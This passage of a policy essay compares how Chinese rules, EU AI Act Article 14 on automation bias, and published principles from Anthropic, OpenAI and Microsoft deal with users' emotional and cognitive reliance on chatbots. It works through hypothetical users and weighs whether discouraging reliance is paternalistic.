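董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, defend regulating functional services less strictly than companions. They argue that people use functional services to get information or finish a task, and that equally strict rules would burden companies and spread regulators too thinly. That is a good reason not to put two-hour reminders in a translation app. But their claim that functional services are low-risk is mainly about emotional harm, and a tool can weaken someone's judgement without involving their emotions.

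A work assistant loses the exclusion if it begins to offer sustained emotional interaction. Suppose an office worker uses an assistant to write reports and, after her divorce, starts talking to it every night. 董 and 汪 suggest four signs of emotional interaction: the exchanges continue over time, the system adapts to the user, its replies go beyond the task, and the purpose is no longer mainly practical. Her conversations show all four. But the legal definition they propose covers only products whose main function or feature is an emotional relationship. An assistant sold for office work might fall outside it, and so might GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that many people came to love.

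Another proposal would classify each conversation instead of the product. Singer and Sheehan describe three criteria from Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft Chinese technical standards: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies to them, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. An exchange that met any two would count as an emotional interaction. The office worker's nightly conversations would probably qualify, but so might an exchange in which a customer-service bot detected anger in a message and apologised warmly. The final Measures use the word "sustained", which implies that only exchanges continuing over days or weeks count. That would exclude most customer-service exchanges.

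### Europe's rule on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act addresses cognitive reliance, but only for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in education and employment, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee such a system to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, and disregard its output or stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

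The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, took effect on 27 July. According to Garrigues, another law firm, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

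Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications to get through by Friday, and the software puts 20 names at the top. The provider has included a page on automation bias in the manual and a reminder above the list. The recruiter has read both and understands automation bias. She still starts at the top of the list, reads those 20 applications carefully and skims the rest, because she doesn't have time to read them all carefully.

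She knows about the bias, but it still affects her choices. In Skitka's experiments, telling people to verify an aid's prompts made no difference to their errors, so there is little reason to expect the reminder above the list to help.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act puts the duty to enable awareness on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. The provider could change the design, for example by hiding the ranking until the recruiter has made her own first selection, but only her employer can give her more time. The Act does separately require employers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though they can still be short of time.

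Awareness is also hard for a regulator to check. A test on automation bias would show only whether the recruiter knew what it was. Measuring what she does would be better. Her employer could occasionally move a few strong applications to the bottom of the list, count how many she finds, and return any she misses to their original places before anyone is rejected. If she finds none of them, the oversight isn't working.

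### What developers tell their models

Neither set of rules covers most people who ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot's developer largely determines how much it encourages them to rely on it, and several developers have published the principles they want their models to follow. These principles apply to both cognitive and emotional reliance, but the developers can change them.

Under Anthropic's constitution (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it "on reflection". If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it, Claude can simply supply it. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that the dependence is bad for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares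 about the person having other sources too.

In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, against language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A year later it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes these values. Faithfulness is the foundation of the other four. The model should serve what people value and normally treat their instructions as the best evidence of what that is.

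Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and should fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

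### A man who asks every day what to decide

Suppose a man asks a chatbot every evening what he should decide. Today he asks whether to lend his brother £500, whether to swap a shift and whether to see a friend on Saturday. He follows the advice, which is usually sensible.

China's Measures would not apply to a chatbot that only answered a user's questions. If the chatbot also comforted the user every evening, the provider would have to remind them that they were talking to an AI once it noticed that they were over-dependent. The chatbot could still tell the user what to do about a loan, provided it didn't manipulate them into an unreasonable decision that harmed them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act wouldn't protect the user even after 2027, because a general chatbot that gives personal advice is not a high-risk system under the Act.

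Under Anthropic's test, a good reply depends on what Claude knows about him. On the first evening, Claude has no reason to think he would regret asking, and it can say that he shouldn't lend money he needs for the rent. If he mentions after a month that he no longer trusts himself to choose anything, that is evidence that the habit is bad for him, and Claude might ask what he is inclined to do before giving its own opinion. But if Claude has no memory of earlier conversations, it can follow the constitution perfectly in each one and still miss the pattern.

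Two of OpenAI's values conflict here. Faithfulness is a reason to give him the decision he asked for, since his instruction is normally the best evidence of what he wants, while human agency is a reason to leave the choice with him. A reply could partly satisfy both by advising against the loan and naming the one fact that would change the advice, such as whether his brother repaid the last loan. Because faithfulness is the foundation, a model trained on this document would probably answer more directly than one trained on Anthropic's, at least until he said something that cast doubt on what he wanted.

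Microsoft's order of priorities covers what a model should do when someone tries to stop it, but a man who relies on a chatbot's advice may not be trying to stop it. He can close the window or ignore the advice whenever he likes, so he has all the control over the chatbot that he could need. He may still lose control over his own life, because a model could obey every command to shut down while making all his decisions for him. If Microsoft wants "human control" to cover this case, the phrase has to include people's control over their own choices as well as over the machine.

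These conclusions come from reading documents, and models don't always behave as their developers intend. A researcher could check the conclusions by writing a month of the man's questions, sending them to each company's model with memory switched on, and comparing how often the model decided for him in the first and last weeks.

### Is it paternalistic to discourage reliance?

The man might reasonably object that he is an adult who asked a clear question, and that a chatbot that answers by asking how he feels about it is treating him like a patient. Rich people pay advisers to tell them what to do with their money, and nobody reminds them every two hours that they could decide for themselves. Discouraging reliance may also do the most harm to people with few alternatives. Someone who can't organise a letter without help gains nothing from being encouraged to try alone. Some of GPT-4o's users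 made this complaint when others described their use of it as addiction.

Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that people often see "various forms of paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful", so it judges reliance by the user's own standards. A programmer who needs a script by noon and will never use the language again would be happy to have copied it, but a student who copies the same script the night before an exam would probably wish she hadn't. Claude can treat them differently because they want different things, without deciding that one way of life is better than the other.

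This seems the right principle. It explains why we don't mind when a friend refuses to give us cigarettes after we've told her we're quitting, though we would resent the same refusal from a stranger. It also somewhat protects the man from the company, which can't justify discouraging him merely because it thinks people should be independent.

A test based on what a user would endorse on reflection is hard to apply. No one can observe what the user would endorse, so the model has to guess, usually from a few lines of text. Users can't answer with much confidence either, because the answer depends on how the habit is affecting them. If asking a model for a year makes people worse at deciding alone, they would want to know that before endorsing the habit, but researchers can't yet tell them whether it does.

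The answer may also depend on whether he considers one evening or the whole year. He might be glad he asked about the loan, the shift, the Saturday and each of the several hundred decisions before them, but still be dismayed to realise that he hadn't made a decision alone since the previous winter. A model that applies the test to each request separately will approve them all and never consider the year-long pattern that would trouble him.

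Another difficulty is that a wish to defer can itself come from dependence. We can't simply trust the view the man held before he started, since people often learn that they were wrong to refuse help. But if we trust only his present view, any dependence will pass the test once it has lasted long enough for him to get used to it.

A developer could avoid some guesswork about what a user wants by having the chatbot ask. Early on, when nothing urgent was at stake, it could ask whether the user wanted answers or help working things out, and whether that differed between money, work and family. It could ask again every few months and show the user how many decisions they had brought to it since then. The user's reply would be better informed if they had just spent a week without the chatbot and could compare.

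He would have to be free to change the setting, or the developer would be overruling him. He would be most tempted to change it on evenings when a decision was hard, which is also when he would get the most practice from making the decision himself. A one-day delay before the change took effect would be a reasonable compromise, as long as he had chosen the delay too.
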